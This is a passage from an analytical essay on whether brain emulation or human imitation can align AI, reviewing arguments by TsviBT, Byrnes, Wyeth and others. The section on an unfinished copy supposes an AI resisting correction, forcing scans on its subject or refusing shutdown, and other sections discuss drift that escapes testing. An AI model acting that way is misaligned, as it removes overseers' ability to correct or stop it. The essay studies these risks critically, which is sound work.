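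But in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes recommends copying human drives selectively, leaving out bloodlust and the pleasure people take in their enemies' suffering. Someone designing a new mind could try to do that, but a faithful copy of Maria would include whatever she has of both. Byrnes also warns that even good drives may produce different behaviour without a human body and upbringing.

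Human likeness may matter most when existing rules no longer give an answer. In his next essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith points out that people extend and revise their concepts, as when someone who saw nothing wrong with eating meat later decides it is wrong. A world transformed by AI would require many such decisions, and people would probably want AI to help with them. An AI with a slightly different concept of harm might follow every current instruction and still give advice that people would reject if they fully understood it. A copy of Maria would be more likely to extend the concept as she would, but other people might have good reasons to disagree with her.

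## The risks of stopping part way to a copy

All of this assumes that the engineers finish. They might instead run out of money when their system plans and argues like Maria but cares little about patients. Or they might publish methods that help someone else build an AI that doesn't resemble any person.

### How partial emulations could speed up AI

TsviBT, an AI safety researcher, thinks that anyone who aims for whole brain emulation will probably do harm. In the 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, TsviBT accepts that a finished emulation would be very valuable, because the emulated person could make themself more intelligent and then stop AI from killing everyone. Power might corrupt that person, but TsviBT thinks the risk would be worth taking, given how dangerous AI already is.

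The harm comes from the work that leads to a full copy. Some brains, and some parts of a brain, are much easier to emulate than others. Mouse brains are smaller than human ones, some regions are easier to reach, and a neuron's electrical signals are better understood than the slow chemical changes behind learning. Researchers will therefore learn to emulate the easier parts years before the rest. TsviBT's definition of a partial brain emulation includes systems that don't speak or think, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. Publishing the tools to build such a model would do about as much damage as building it.

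AI developers could take whichever parts make a system more capable and ignore the parts that make a person kind. When a commenter proposed starting with mice for safety, TsviBT replied that somebody else could enlarge the emulated mouse cortex and train it. On this view, solving anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad", and the benefit would come only at the end.

The argument depends on the chance of finishing and on how the harm done along the way compares with the benefit of a complete emulation. To take invented numbers, suppose a project has ten stages, each finished stage does 1 unit of harm by speeding up AI, and a complete emulation brings 50 units of benefit. Finishing then brings a net benefit of 40 units, and stalling halfway does 5 units of harm. If those are the only possible outcomes, the project is worth starting when its chance of finishing is better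 than one in nine. TsviBT gives no figures, but clearly thinks the chance of finishing is low and the harm large.

Some organizations already want partial results. According to TsviBT, the company Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Astera Neuro has a similar plan and funding. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* describes an earlier version of the worry, that some teams would use models of neuron groups as calculating tools without caring whether the models were accurate.

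TsviBT concedes that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, and attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress. That may be right, but it makes the argument a forecast about discoveries nobody has made. The brain's methods might also suit computers badly.

TsviBT doubts that secrecy would solve the problem, because the methods of such a large project would have to stay secret for many years. Copying a brain without understanding it would not avoid the problem either. In practice, researchers would need partial models to test their methods, and a method that copies a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex.

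### Filling gaps with machine learning

Researchers copying a brain can use a trainable component in place of a part they cannot measure. For example, gene activity can change how a neuron behaves over several hours, and nobody can track this in every cell of a living brain. The researchers could adjust the component until the whole system solves problems or answers questions as a person would.

TsviBT argues that this makes the system more capable faster than it makes it more human-like. Many learning rules might make the system work, but only a few would change it as experience changes a person. It is also easier to score a system for being useful than for being human-like or good. TsviBT imagines an emulation that matches a human for 30 seconds, then slowly diverges as its inhuman learning rules take effect and becomes an increasingly alien intelligence.

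A copy of Maria made this way would begin with what the scan captured. It would need to learn very little in the first half-minute, so it would look excellent in a short test. Over a working day it would have to learn much more, and its mistakes could compound as an ordinary imitator's do.

Evidence from medicine gives the claim some support. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak, whereas small molecular changes can alter how they learn and feel. For instance, some antidepressants change emotional processing, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might therefore stay coherent while its personality changed, as a person's might after years on a drug. But most people who take antidepressants remain decent, so the evidence doesn't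 show that values would be among the first things lost.

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a 2023 dialogue about running copies of AI safety researchers at high speed, one participant worried that researchers would keep adjusting parameters until a bad model happened to fit the data well. Another suggested training a giant network to predict neural activity. Lisa Thiergart, who has written about whole brain emulation, replied that this would probably remove the reason to expect an upload to be better aligned than other AI.

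The dialogue also includes a proposal for catching such errors. Researchers could record the activity of a brain organoid, a small clump of human neurons grown in a laboratory, then slice and scan it and check whether a model built from the scan reproduces the activity. This would be a good test of how neurons work, but it couldn't show whether a copy had someone's values, because an organoid has no behaviour to compare.

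Wyeth's plan records Maria's brain only coarsely and leaves training to supply everything else, so by TsviBT's standard her imitator lacks almost everything a copy would need. The plan does train the system to match Maria rather than to be useful, which removes one pressure that could make it less like her. But TsviBT replies that imitation training has already produced language models that copy people fairly well without generalising as people do.

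### Is a wiring map different?

TsviBT grants several exceptions. An emulation of the brain's electrical activity without its learning might be easy to build and useful. Partial emulations might be harder for others to exploit than the essay assumes. Racing to finish an emulation might also be right if another group had already discovered the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet built an AI with them. In the invented project, for example, if another group has already completed nine stages, the last stage adds 1 unit of harm and 50 units of benefit.

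*Connectomics*, the mapping of which neurons connect to which, is the exception that caused the most argument. Byrnes argued for it in April 2023 in the post *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, and defended it in a long exchange under TsviBT's essay. He agreed that a project aimed at a true human emulation would produce dangerous results along the way, but thought a wiring map would mostly help with safety.

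He bases this on the division between the brain's learning and steering subsystems. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI developers would want. A full map would add little for them, because thousands of papers already describe the cortex and a map records its state at one moment without showing how it learns.

The steering subsystem, by contrast, consists of a few thousand groups of neurons with functions such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that scientists characterise about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map could show which groups to study first, and so help researchers learn how compassion works. AI companies can build powerful systems without that knowledge, so they have little reason to look for it.

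TsviBT replied that a project aiming at whole brain emulation would map the cortex as well. TsviBT also doesn't trust anyone to pick out the safe projects, and compared the choice to buying a used car. There is probably a good one on the lot, but the buyer can't tell which. Byrnes thought this was an overreaction. He said that past excuses for dangerous research may make us suspicious of a new one, but we still have to assess it.

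They also disagreed about whether knowledge of human drives would be enough. In a separate note, TsviBT argues that a highly capable mind needs a source of new knowledge and that this source involves deep change, so a designer would have to understand how values survive such changes. Byrnes objected that parents hand the world to their children without solving this problem. TsviBT answered that we already know roughly what values children will have because they are human, but we have no such assurance about a newly designed mind.

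The dispute is partly about time. TsviBT thinks human-level AI is more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1 per cent chance of solving alignment within ten years. Byrnes puts the chance of having that long below half. He hopes for a basic map of the human brain by 2040 or 2050, so his project also depends on AI arriving fairly slowly.

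Byrnes's case is convincing for the steering subsystem, but a map of the whole brain covers much more than that. Researchers who accept his reasoning could map the deep regions first and leave the cortex for later. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) quotes sceptics who point out that scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986 and still have no convincing digital worm. This offers some reassurance about wiring maps in general, because wiring alone evidently reveals little about how a brain works, but it also makes copying Maria soon less likely.

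### The plan in the 2025 report

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which TsviBT criticises, proposes starting with small animals. Researchers would emulate their brains completely, learn how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and use this to infer how neurons behave in larger brains. In mice, for example, a synapse's size predicts its strength. Zanichelli and colleagues think cell-by-cell recordings of a whole human brain will probably never be possible, so a human emulation would need to rely heavily on such inferences.

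TsviBT sees this as partly a plan to fill gaps by training, but acknowledges that this may read too much into it. The distinction matters because a rule learned from real neurons is more likely to be right about human neurons than a component trained until the whole system performs well. But synapse size indicates only one electrical property of a synapse, not how the synapse will change over time.

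Maximilian Schons, who led work on the report, denies that the benefits come only when the copy is finished. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, he describes brain models as scientific instruments that could replace some experiments, for instance in mental health research. That is a good reason to build them, but it doesn't answer TsviBT's claim about AI risk. Schons at first hoped that brain data would make AI share our values, but he says he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast.

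### Low-fidelity copies that arrive in time

A rough copy might still be worth having if it helped with safety research before more dangerous AI arrived. A commenter on TsviBT's essay expected brain recordings to yield "t-humans", which behave like a person for t seconds. Many short runs could then work together, each answering a small part of a question and passing its answer on.

TsviBT asked whether 30-second humans could save the world in five years, and what they would add to existing AI, which can already work for much longer. A 30-second copy that spent its first 24 seconds reading a 100-word note from the previous copy, at 250 words a minute, would have six seconds left to think. Wyeth's idea of a 20-second copy that warns someone about a bad step in her reasoning is more realistic, because it doesn't need a long chain of notes.

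Detailed emulations would also be expensive. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. Its author expects human-level AI well before such emulations are possible. If so, emulations will come too late to help, and partial emulations may also come too late to do much of the damage TsviBT fears.

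Another commenter argued that leaks hardly matter when AI companies are making such rapid progress without them. TsviBT replied that if an emulation would have some decisive ability that AI lacks, its makers must at some point put that ability into a computer, where others can take it. If it would have no such ability, TsviBT argued, it can't save anyone. TsviBT overlooks the possibility that people would value a copy because they trusted it, even if it could do nothing new. But people would have the least reason to trust a rough copy whose gaps were filled by training.

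### A copy that knows it is unfinished

In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth accepts that a half-finished copy could be dangerous even to the person being copied. He wants the program to know that it is "a partial upload that wants to be completed". It would act on its best guess about what Maria wants while continuing to learn about her, and it would be *corrigible*, meaning it would let people correct it or switch it off. Without this, he says, the program might kill her partway through the process.

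Suppose the imitator wants to close a clinic and Maria tells it not to. A finished copy might reasonably think it had noticed something she missed. An unfinished copy should suspect that it lacks whatever leads her to object, and should leave the clinic open while the engineers investigate.

This attitude is hard to get from imitation alone. Maria doesn't think of herself as an incomplete version of someone else, so an imitator that copied this perfectly would trust its own judgement too much. The engineers would have to add the belief that it is unfinished, and keep it while training made everything else more like her. They would also have to be careful about the wish to be completed, because a system that wanted this above all might scan Maria against her will or refuse to let her stop the project.

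A system's willingness to accept correction helps only if somebody notices that it needs correcting. If the system is human-like for 30 seconds but drifts over several months, a short test won't reveal the drift, and by the time it shows, the system may no longer accept correction. An incomplete copy of Maria might also lack her willingness to admit a mistake from the start.

Wyeth thinks these problems would matter less as the technology improved, and that an instant, complete scan might remove the need for corrigibility altogether. That seems too optimistic, especially as he expects copies to drift from their originals. A finished copy that goes on learning would still need correction, though for different reasons.

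### Nearly human values

Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, has argued that an AI with almost the right values could be worse than one with completely alien values. He calls the first case a near miss. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might kill everyone, but it would have little reason to fill the universe with beings that can suffer. An AI with nearly human values would probably try to fill the universe with minds, and a single error about what is good for them could make all their lives terrible.

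Maria wants people to live and not to be in pain. A copy that had only her wish to keep people alive might force treatment on millions of dying patients indefinitely. A copy of her drives might include whatever pleasure she takes in an enemy's suffering but leave out the shame that stops her from acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning could even infer −R instead of her reward function R, and the resulting system would have a detailed model of what Maria cares about but pursue the opposite.

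Most errors would not have this effect. Getting Maria's taste in music wrong, for example, would do little harm. The argument applies when the error concerns how minds should fare, the system has enough power to affect a great many of them, and nobody can correct it. A grant-making imitator whose decisions the trustees can reverse doesn't meet those conditions, but an emulation that took control of the world to save it might. The danger therefore depends on the power people give an unfinished copy as much as on how close it is to Maria.

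Whether a nearly human AI is worse than an alien one also depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Suppose a nearly human AI has a 99 per cent chance of creating 1,000 units of happiness and a 1 per cent chance of creating 1,000 units of suffering, while an alien AI creates 1 unit of suffering by accident and no happiness. The nearly human AI causes ten times as much suffering on average, so someone who cares only about suffering should prefer the alien one. But someone who also values happiness should prefer the nearly human one, unless they count a unit of suffering as more than 110 times as important as a unit of happiness.

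Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the alien AI might cause more suffering than this, for example by running detailed simulations of people to predict them. Still, Tomasik's argument shows that getting closer to human values does not always improve the outcome.

### Whether the copy itself could be harmed

The engineers might also harm the unfinished copy. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe ten ways people might wrong an AI that deserves moral consideration while trying to align it, including destroying it, systematically deceiving it and making it suffer. They apply these to whole brain emulations. Correcting Maria's copy could easily involve all three. The engineers might tell it made-up stories about forged letters, delete the version that gave the wrong answer, and run the next one through the same test.

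Incomplete emulations could also have problems that no human has had. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* warns that incorrect learning rules might push an emulation into states that a biological brain can't enter, with unpredictable consequences. If some of those states were painful, doctors would have no experience of treating them. An emulation without learning rules couldn't form new memories, so it might be frightened every time somebody started it, without knowing that this had happened before.

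All this matters only if such a system can feel anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks it probably can't, arguing in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026) that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. If he is right, even a perfect emulation of Maria would feel nothing when the engineers deleted it. He still thinks building AI that merely seems conscious is a bad idea.

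The preprint *The Mousing Problem* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that brain emulation turns digital suffering into something scientists can measure. It starts from a March 2026 demonstration in which the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain, based on the brain's complete wiring diagram, to a simulated body. But Seth would deny that an emulation felt pain even if it reproduced every measurable response to injury, so measurements can't settle the question without a theory of which processes produce feelings.

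The copy's statements about itself may not help either. A text model of Maria would beg for its life if Maria would have written such a plea, whether or not the model felt afraid. An emulation of only the regions involved in pain might suffer and be unable to tell anyone. The engineers should therefore not assume that the most talkative system is the most likely to be harmed.

They could try to avoid the problem by leaving out the circuits that produce pain and distress. But if Byrnes is right that human kindness comes from innate drives, some of those circuits may be part of why Maria cares about patients in pain. Without them, the copy might be protected from suffering but also be more dangerous to other people.
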